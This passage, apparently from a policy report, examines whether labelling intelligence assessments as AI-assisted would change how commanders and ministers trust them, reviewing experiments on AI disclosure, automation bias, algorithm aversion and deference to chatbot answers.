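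A label might have led someone to check the report earlier. The officials exposed the error in the short time before the boarding, so the check probably did not take long, and someone could have done it before any aircraft took off. Earlier readers may have had no reason to ask questions, whereas the British officials in the Turing Institute's exercise knew that AI was involved and asked them.

This argument depends on officials having found the error because they knew about the AI. They discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot and that the report was wrong about the cargo, but the public accounts do not establish which discovery led to the other. If they learned about the chatbot first and then checked its answer, a label would probably have saved time. If a specialist first saw that the manifest did not fit the finding and then asked how the analyst had reached it, learning about the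 AI only explained an error that had already been found.

Commanders might also have ignored a label. Hegseth's strategy aimed to put AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to a memo that The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN. If most of them use AI to draft or tidy their reports, most reports will carry the label. In the example with 1,000 findings, labelling only the 100 unreviewed ones would let readers tell reports that are right half the time from those that are right 90% of the time. If analysts also labelled every reviewed report in which AI had corrected the grammar, readers would soon learn to ignore the label.

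Some readers might even have found the report more convincing with a label. "AI-enabled analysis of signals intelligence" could suggest that the system had found a pattern in secret data that no human analyst would have spotted, especially to officers whose superiors were urging them to use AI. The analyst sent the finding out despite knowing exactly how it had come about, so a label would have told the analyst nothing new. This is only weak evidence of how commanders would have behaved, because people who use a chatbot may defer to it for reasons that do not apply to someone reading a report, such as the "cognitive surrender" that Defense One (2026) describes.

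A label could have done harm if the ship really had been carrying weapons components. The commanders might have dismissed the report because a chatbot was involved, and the cargo would then have reached its destination. A label is useful here only if it leads readers to check the finding, and the commanders had little time to do that.

An unchecked answer from a chatbot is probably less likely to reach a minister than a commander, because ministers usually read assessments that several people have discussed and edited, any of whom might have asked to see the manifest. If one did reach a minister, the minister would be less likely to catch it. By then the assessment might attribute the finding to "a US military report" without mentioning the chatbot, and a minister has no staff on hand who can read a cargo list and recognise a pump.

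I think an AI label alone would have had a fair chance of prompting an earlier check, but a specific caveat would have had a much better chance. The analyst could have written, "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has confirmed it." A commander who read that would have known which claim was weak and whom to call, and could have called while the aircraft were still on the ground.

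## Experiments that change only the AI label

Experiments that change only the AI label can show how their participants respond to it, though not whether the commanders in the Chinese ship episode would have checked the report sooner if it had carried one.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the AI label on intelligence assessments, or to have done so with ministers or senior officials as the readers. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli and colleagues, 2025), the closest study, is a registered plan to survey 1,000 to 1,300 Italian politicians and administrators. Each would choose eight times between two research summaries that differed in price, delivery time and producer. The producer would be a group of experts, an AI model, or an AI model with experts reviewing its output. The choices can show which summary participants would order, but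 not whether the label would make them believe it less, because they don't read any of the summaries.

Intelligence professionals sometimes take part in experiments. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested how well 32 analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones. But we have to rely on studies of the public, students and a few professional groups for evidence on the effect of an AI label.

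### Trust in people who disclose AI use

*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reported 13 experiments, and in all of them people trusted a person or firm less after learning that they had used AI. The university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives the number of participants as more than 5,000, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives it as more than 3,000. They included students, legal analysts and hiring managers. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

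Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use. An office that sends out an apparently unlabelled report, as in the ship episode, could therefore lose more trust when readers find out than if it had labelled the report.

In a follow-up experiment reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 Americans to imagine working at a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a loading symbol. All then rated their trust in the director, for example by saying whether they would give him a critical task without being able to monitor him.

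The average trust rating was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a drop of about 15%. The ratings in the two groups overlapped heavily. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had not seen the disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect. Because there were so few participants, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate, although a replication found the same pattern.

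Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper and accepted way. They argue that readers first find the use of AI unusual, then doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. In written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, one participant complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove the sequence, because the researchers measured these impressions without varying them separately.

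Sincerity probably matters more in a letter of dismissal than in an intelligence assessment, which is impersonal by design. The doubt about commitment is more relevant to intelligence, since a minister expects the analyst to have read the file. But the experiment did not test whether readers believed what the letter said, and those who thought less of the director had no reason to doubt that Mayers had lost his job.

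### Belief in labelled policy messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested belief more directly. In July 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading a short message supporting it. The four proposals included paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for harmful posts.

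OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told one group that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and another that it came from a human policy expert with the same training. They told the third group nothing about the author. The averages were very similar:

| Stated author | Rise in support, in points | Rated accuracy, 0 to 100 |
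|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, even though 94.6% of participants in the AI group believed that AI had written the message.

The study may also have missed a small effect. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have lowered support by up to 1.7 points or raised it by up to 2. Even a fall of 1.7 points would cancel less than a fifth of the message's persuasive effect. Compared with the human label, the AI label could plausibly have lowered support by up to 2.9 points or raised it by up to 0.8. The exception was older participants, whose support was about 3 points lower with the AI label than with the human one.

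Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label made little difference because the messages relied on evidence, which tends to persuade people whoever presents it. They had instructed GPT-4o to include two sources of facts or statistics and a quotation from an expert in each message. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset any effect of "AI". If "AI" lowered belief by two points and "expert" raised it by two, the result would look the same as if neither word mattered. An official label that states only that AI was used might therefore lower belief more than this one did.

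### How both results can hold

A reader can think less of an author and still find the argument convincing. Schilke and Reimann asked participants whether they would rely on a person, while Gallegos and colleagues asked theirs whether they agreed with a proposal. A reader might, for example, refuse to hire a consultant who uses ChatGPT but still accept the consultant's figures on college sport.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower than the other readers did on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range, but their support for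 basic income was almost the same.

Wang and colleagues point out that support for a policy probably reflects settled political views, which one article is unlikely to change. This limits what we can infer about intelligence from measures of policy support. Rated accuracy is a closer match, because a minister who reads that a port is likely to close has to decide whether the claim is true. The label had a small effect on rated accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, but their sample was smaller and their label described the AI as an "expert".

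The British penalty was also smaller among people who had first read a brief, neutral description of generative AI. The results imply a drop of about 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for the others. Both this experiment and the American one took place in mid-2024, when many people still knew little about the technology, so the penalty may have shrunk since. However, Ober reports that frequent AI users in the 13 trust experiments still trusted people less after a disclosure of AI use. *I Use AI at Work*, an article by Schilke and Reimann for the Mexican business school EGADE, adds that the effect was weaker among people who considered AI accurate. A reader's opinion of AI seems to matter more than how often they use it.

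A noticeable loss of trust in an assessment can leave a policymaker's belief much as it was. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign port will close to shipping, and an assessment puts the chance at 70%. If the minister gives the assessment 80% of the weight and their own view 20%, their new estimate will be 62%. If an AI label reduces the assessment's weight by 16%, to about 67%, the estimate will be 57%. Both figures count as "likely" on the Probability Yardstick. These numbers are invented, and a trust rating in a survey isn't literally a weight.

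Trust in the author matters less when readers can check the evidence themselves. The minister can look at a published photograph of barriers across the harbour, but has to take the analyst's word for what a secret intercept says. Gallegos and colleagues' explanation for their result is therefore also a reason to expect a larger effect in intelligence, where readers can check so little.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims that the images implied. Belief fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The image in these posts was the evidence for the claim, so a label that cast doubt on the image also weakened the claim.

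AI can likewise either edit an intelligence assessment or supply evidence for it. Using a language model only to tidy the prose doesn't change the evidence, but if a classifier identified the ships in the harbour, the judgement depends on the classifier. A general "AI was used" label covers both cases, so readers who can't tell which applies may doubt the tidied report too much and the classifier too little.

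In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and accurate ones less so. This result is more troubling, because intelligence readers who reacted the same way would trust false findings more and accurate ones less. However, it comes from only one experiment, which used social media posts.

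### "Checked by a person"

Many official labels would describe AI that assists a human author, and Schilke and Reimann tested whether such wording preserves trust. They told some participants that AI had only proofread the work, and others that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Ober reports that trust still fell in every case.

Belief in the content may be easier to protect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A more precise label could correct that assumption. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (January 2026), a study of news readers, compared disclosures with different levels of detail. It found that some disclosures did not reduce trust, but it also found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news.

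A short label also doesn't show how thorough the human check was. "Reviewed by an analyst" might mean that someone corrected the spelling, or that someone traced every claim to its source. An official who knows the office's procedures may know which, but participants in an online survey cannot. If the label gives readers no way to distinguish the two versions, it is reasonable for them to distrust both equally.

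AI use can affect a text even if readers don't know about it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) showed people unlabelled posts that AI had altered and found no significant effect overall. But it warns that AI which adds new material can make a post seem more credible even though no one has verified the addition. A chatbot asked to improve the style of an intelligence report, for example, might add a plausible sentence about a ship's previous voyages. The report would seem better researched, and the reader would have no reason to question that sentence in particular.

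### What readers infer from a missing label

When some reports carry an AI label, readers may assume that the others are free of AI. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this in April 2025 with 877 people in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

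Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. People who had seen labels also rated the unlabelled images about 2 points higher. Much of that increase may have been justified, because it was clearest for the real photographs. The increase for unlabelled AI images was only about 1 point, which could have been chance. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, so the small effect is probably real.

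The less consistently analysts label AI-enriched reports, the less a missing label should reassure a reader that AI wasn't involved. Suppose AI contributes to 600 of every 1,000 reports, and analysts label 400 of those. AI then contributed to 200 of the 600 unlabelled reports. A reader who sees no label should lower the chance that AI was involved from 60% to about 33%, rather than assume it wasn't. If analysts labelled no reports at all, the chance would stay at 60%.

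Partial labelling can also make readers suspicious of everything. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people who know that only some texts are AI-generated distrust the ones they suspect. Even with no other texts to compare, readers do not always assume that an unlabelled text was written by a person. Gallegos and colleagues showed people a message without a label and asked who had written it. Of these readers, 39% thought a person had, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. A minister's guess would probably depend on what the office had said about its methods and whether earlier reports had carried labels.

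### One judgement under three labels

Suppose an assessment reads, "It is likely that the port will close to foreign ships within two weeks. Our confidence is moderate, because the judgement rests on satellite images and one intercepted order." Three groups of officials receive this text. It is labelled as written by analysts for the first group, written by an AI system for the second, and drafted by an AI system and checked by analysts for the third.

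Suppose officials who see the first label rate their trust in the office at 80 out of 100 and put the chance of closure at 65%. If the second label reduced trust by as much as Schilke and Reimann found in their examples, the trust rating would fall to between 64 and 67. Based on the range from Gallegos and colleagues, we would expect the estimated chance of closure to be between about 62% and 66%. The British result suggests that officials would also rate the assessment's accuracy about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale.

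Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the third label would still lower trust, even though analysts had checked the work. Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this wording. But if naming AI as the sole author barely changes belief, adding a human check is unlikely to lower it further.

| Label | Trust in the office, out of 100 | Estimated chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
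| Analysts wrote it | 80 | 65% |
| AI wrote it | 64 to 67 | 62% to 66% |
| AI drafted it, analysts checked it | Below 80 | Probably close to 65% |

These predictions could easily fail for a trained reader who knows the office that issued the assessment. Schilke and Reimann note that their follow-up concerned trust in strangers. A minister who has read the office's assessments for two years has seen many of its judgements turn out right or wrong, and one line about AI may matter little compared with that record. But a minister who had always assumed that analysts wrote every word might feel misled, and the office could then lose more trust than a stranger would.

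The name of the issuing body may also influence officials more than the label does. Gallegos and colleagues removed mentions of institutions from their messages and warn that their results are less representative of institutional communication. A respected name above the judgement on the port might give that judgement too much authority, as with the Iraq dossier, and officials might overlook a label that ought to worry them.

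The reader's own position also matters. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Zakary Tormala and colleagues found people were more open to opposing policy views when they believed those views came from AI. A minister who has just told Parliament that the port will stay open might find it easier to accept a contrary judgement from a machine than from an official who seems to be taking sides. A minister who wants to dismiss the judgement could equally use the AI label as an excuse. The label's effect may also differ between experts and novices.

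Finally, a label might change what officials do more than what they believe. The 16 officials in the Turing Institute's exercise responded to AI-enriched findings by asking questions, and an official who doubts the judgement on the port can ring the analyst. By contrast, in experiments on the public, Wang and colleagues found that the AI label slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about basic income, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were a little less inclined to seek more information about labelled posts. But members of the public can move on to another article, while an official deciding whether to divert ships from the port still needs an answer, and the label might prompt them to ring the analyst.

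## Experiments on which readers defer to machine advice

An AI label can change every reader's belief without changing the group's average. Suppose 100 officials read the page about the crate of lathes, and without a label each would put the probability of a covert purchase at 50%. With the label, the 50 who think of AI as more thorough than any analyst raise their estimates to 60%, and the 50 who think of chatbots that invent facts lower theirs to 40%. The average is still 50%, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the label had no effect. The small differences that Gallegos and colleagues found could mask a split like this.

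Readers can divide in this way because the label "AI" identifies the kind of adviser but not its quality, so they rely on what they already believe about AI. How much the advice changes their judgement also depends on how well they think they could answer the question themselves and on whether the advice fits their existing view. Researchers studied these influences before chatbots became common, using simple or imaginary algorithms. Those systems are out of date, but the experiments also gave other participants similar advice from a person, a comparison that some newer work lacks.

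### Familiarity with AI

Armed forces have shot down the wrong aircraft both by trusting machines and by overruling them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

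In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an aircraft identification experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

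After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft under a time limit of ten or seven seconds, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep their own or switch. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized all this, along with whether the recommendation was correct.

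Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), experience (whether they could program or had knowingly used AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). People with no background switched after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it.

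The percentage for the last group is based on little data. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The percentages come from a curve fitted to everyone's answers, and the 16% appears to be the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the published equation gives about 19%. So the most knowledgeable participants probably switched about as often as those who knew nothing. The bulge in the middle of the curve is based on more people, but it amounts to only about five extra switches per 100 recommendations.

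The AI was sometimes right, so switching to its answer was not always a mistake. A better sign of calibrated trust is how often switching corrected an error among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, since they had the most to gain from advice. When these participants switched on the AI's recommendation, they corrected an error only about half the time if they had little background in AI, but nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot.

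The effect of the word "AI" depended on how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Participants switched their answers most often for a thoroughly tested human analyst, and less often for an equally tested algorithm. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a human analyst at the same stage. If officials think the same way, an AI label would increase the influence of a weak system and reduce that of a strong one.

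Participants who trusted AI more than average switched much more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, but the description made little difference to those who trusted AI less. A minister who dislikes AI in general may therefore ignore a sentence about how well a particular classifier has performed.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the personnel who would identify aircraft, because they would be fairly junior. This argument does not extend to ministers. Participants could also look at the wings and tail themselves, whereas a minister reading about the lathes cannot inspect the export records. Participants also had to give an answer, unlike the official in the Turing Institute's exercise who felt unable to decide.

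The survey took place in 2022, and officials have since had more exposure to AI. Someone who reads about AI and uses a chatbot every day would score high on familiarity and fairly high on experience, but might not be able to answer either quiz question. By familiarity alone, the switching rate rose from 19% among the least familiar to a peak of 29%, then fell only to 22% among the most familiar. Everyday exposure may therefore have moved many officials out of the wary group.

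### Professional expertise

Knowing about AI is different from knowing about the subject of the advice. A minister who has followed a region for 20 years may know little about classifiers but have firm views on which front companies matter. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared people with professional knowledge of the subject to people without it.

Their measure, weight on advice, is useful for any study of reliance. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight is the shift towards the advice divided by the advice's distance from the first estimate:

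weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that Britain will formally begin to leave the EU by a certain date. Advice puts the chance at 54%, and the official revises the estimate to 36%. That is 6 of the 24 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 25%. The weight measures reliance on the advice rather than trust in it. It would be 0% if the official ignored the advice and 100% if the official adopted it entirely.

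Logg and colleagues gave participants the same number whether they called the adviser an algorithm or a person, so any difference in how much participants relied on it came from the description. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph. They gave the advice a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction produced similar results. The researchers named this preference "algorithm appreciation", the opposite of algorithm aversion.

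The comparison with professionals included 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public recruited from an online work platform. Everyone repeated the photograph task and made three forecasts. The advice for the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament, and participants read that it was either an algorithm's estimate or the average of the tournament forecasters' estimates.

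The public again gave more weight to the algorithm than to the human adviser. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% typical in research on advice. Logg and colleagues describe this as algorithmic advice falling "on deaf expert ears", but the professionals gave human advice no more weight.

Another of their experiments also suggests that self-confidence makes people less willing to rely on an algorithm. Participants chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus for accuracy. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Experts usually have more confidence in their own judgment.

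The professionals lost some accuracy by ignoring advice. Logg and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which adds the squared error in the probability given to the event happening to the squared error in the probability given to it not happening. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Britain began the process of leaving in time, so the official who stayed at 30% would have scored 0.98. Moving to 36% would have reduced the score to 0.82, moving halfway to the advice, to 42%, would have reduced it to 0.67, and adopting the advice outright would have reduced it to 0.42.

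With human advice, the professionals and the public were about equally accurate. With advice from the "algorithm", the public did better. But the result rests on three events, and the quality of the advice varied enormously between them:

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
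| Britain begins the process of leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

Anyone whose initial estimate on the sanctions question was above 12% would have been more accurate if they had ignored the advice. If Tesla had delivered 4,000 more cars, the error on the Tesla question would have been 1.28 instead of 0.08, and the professionals might have been the more accurate group. The evidence that professionals gave the advice little weight is much stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate.

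The two groups differed in gender and age as well as expertise. The professionals were on average seven years older than the public sample, and all but three were men. They were not full-time forecasters. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7.

Even people who prefer algorithms can give their advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had produced it from 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34%, against 24% for the single person's. An estimate based on 314 people deserves nearly all the weight, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

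These national security professionals are closer to policymakers than any other group in the older experiments. If ministers resemble them, an AI label on the lathe page may change little, because a minister with settled views would discount the page whoever wrote it. However, the professionals received advice from an unexplained algorithm or a crowd of strangers, and a minister may well give more weight to advice from an office they know.

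### Advice that fits what the reader already believes

A reader who has long suspected the front company in the lathe example will accept the classifier's flag more readily than one who has never heard of it, and this can be sound reasoning rather than bias. The classifier flags 90% of real cases and 5% of innocent ones, so a flag should multiply the odds that a case is real by 18. An official who puts the probability at 2% before seeing the flag should raise it to 27%. An official who starts at 20%, because of good earlier intelligence about the company, should raise it to 82%.

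Readers are biased when the weight they give a classifier's flag depends on what they want or expect to hear. Suppose an official multiplies the odds by 18 when the classifier flags a company from a country they distrust, but only by 3 when it flags a company from an allied country. If they start from 2% in both cases, the same evidence takes them to 27% for the first company and 6% for the second. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this pattern selective adherence and tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

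Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. For some the prediction came from an algorithm, and for others it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants stuck with the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's, which is evidence against automation bias.

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

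The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this is because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently come to a head. Tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Civil servants therefore had good reason to be careful about an algorithm's assessment of someone from a minority. The experiment cannot show whether they would have been as careful a few years earlier, or would be now.

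*‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 article in *Public Administration Review*, reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference. Officers who think this way can catch a faulty recommendation, but they will seldom let a good system correct their mistakes.

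The police and the civil servants may have differed because the police saw their hunches about where burglars will strike as expertise, while the civil servants, just after a national scandal about an ethnic stereotype, saw such stereotypes as something to guard against. Ministers' beliefs about foreign governments seem closer to the police officers' hunches, because ministers form them over years, often from secret material, and nobody tells them these beliefs are prejudices. If so, an official who distrusts one country and likes another would use the classifier to confirm both views, and would probably do the same with a human analyst's report.

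In that case, a minister might use an AI label mainly as an excuse, citing "advanced analysis" to accept a welcome finding or "an unproven algorithm" to dismiss an unwelcome one. None of these experiments tested that directly. A researcher could test it by showing officials findings, with and without the label, that agree or disagree with views they had stated a week earlier.

### Following wrong answers from a chatbot

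The algorithms in the older experiments produced a number or a one-word recommendation. A chatbot also gives reasons, in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning.

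The three experiments involved 1,372 people and used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes. Some participants could choose to consult ChatGPT, which was built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

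In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed a correct answer 93% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

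The 80% figure, which has attracted the most attention, overstates the damage because it leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted it and accepted its answer about 42% of the time. Many of them would have chosen the same tempting answer on their own, since people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The faulty chatbot raised that to about 68%, or roughly 14 more mistakes per 100 puzzles.

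People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. This supports the idea that the same message from a machine affects readers differently, although the comparison here is by general trust and reasoning ability, not by knowledge of AI.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The chatbot rows cover the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

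| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 80% | 71% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 20% | 12% |

The 30-second limit made people less accurate throughout, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. It did not make them more deferential, since participants who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 75% of the time without a limit and 72% with one. In the FakeFinder exercise, however, a student team under pressure went ahead with a finding that one of its members openly distrusted. Running out of time on a puzzle matters little, whereas the students thought a war might depend on how quickly they acted, so the puzzles may be a poor model of a crisis.

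The third experiment paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This made them "far more likely to question and override incorrect AI advice", according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), although a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. Policymakers rarely get anything like this feedback. A minister may not learn whether a port closed until months later, and if nobody opens a suspect crate, may never learn what was in it.

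Some reports overstate Shaw and Nave's findings. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, which applies the study to the Pentagon's adoption of chatbots, says that users rely on AI's judgement "even when they know it's wrong". The study did not show this, because participants who followed wrong answers had apparently not recognised them as wrong.

The study also had no human adviser for comparison. Participants might have followed a confident but mistaken tutor just as often as they followed the chatbot, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much depends on the adviser being a machine. Participants also questioned the chatbot themselves, like the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship's manifest, whereas a minister receives a finding after someone else has accepted the reply. Cognitive surrender is therefore a stronger reason to expect unchecked errors in the reports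 that reach ministers than to expect ministers to accept them because of a label.

Even so, anyone could have solved these puzzles in a few minutes with a pencil, yet many people accepted the wrong answer. A minister would have less basis for questioning a fluent paragraph of intelligence.

### Cadets and soldiers

Two recent studies gave machine advice to people with military training. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task in May 2025. The comparison group was the 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

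In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both trial totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for a cadet and 18% for a member of the public, after adjustment for age, sex, background in AI and practice scores.

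The cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did, averaging 0.61 out of 1 on a trust questionnaire compared with the public's 0.59. They were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. Among the public, those who thought AI was generally more accurate than people outnumbered those who did not by 27 percentage points, while among cadets the doubters led by 7. The overall trust scores alone would not have revealed the twofold difference in how often the two groups followed bad advice.

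*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' resistance. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can do the task have little reason to switch their answers. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores but may not account for the whole difference in skill. The cadets also took part two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the public had answered before most people had tried a chatbot.

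The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and interprets this as algorithm aversion. That is doubtful, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so there would have been about 524 rounds of AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds. If these include rounds of agreement, a cadet who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice, and the true rate of aversion could be far lower.

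Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found clearer signs of aversion. Participants used a close replica of an AI system that helps select targets. The experiments' summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Many people fear the opposite, that soldiers will defer to such systems too readily.

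Soldiers can show this caution even when they trust the machine. A soldier who rejects a strike because it would kill a family may fully believe that the algorithm has identified the target correctly. British officials who refuse to take high-stakes action on an AI-enriched finding alone may likewise trust the machine.

The Israeli personnel were less averse to the recommendations and weighed them more thoughtfully when the output came with an explanation, but explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers. The two systems differed in many ways, and a soldier deciding on a strike has more reason to read an explanation than an officer looking at a map of likely burglaries. Greater acceptance is also not always better. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among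 people who knew little about AI. A minister with no technical background could easily be in that position.

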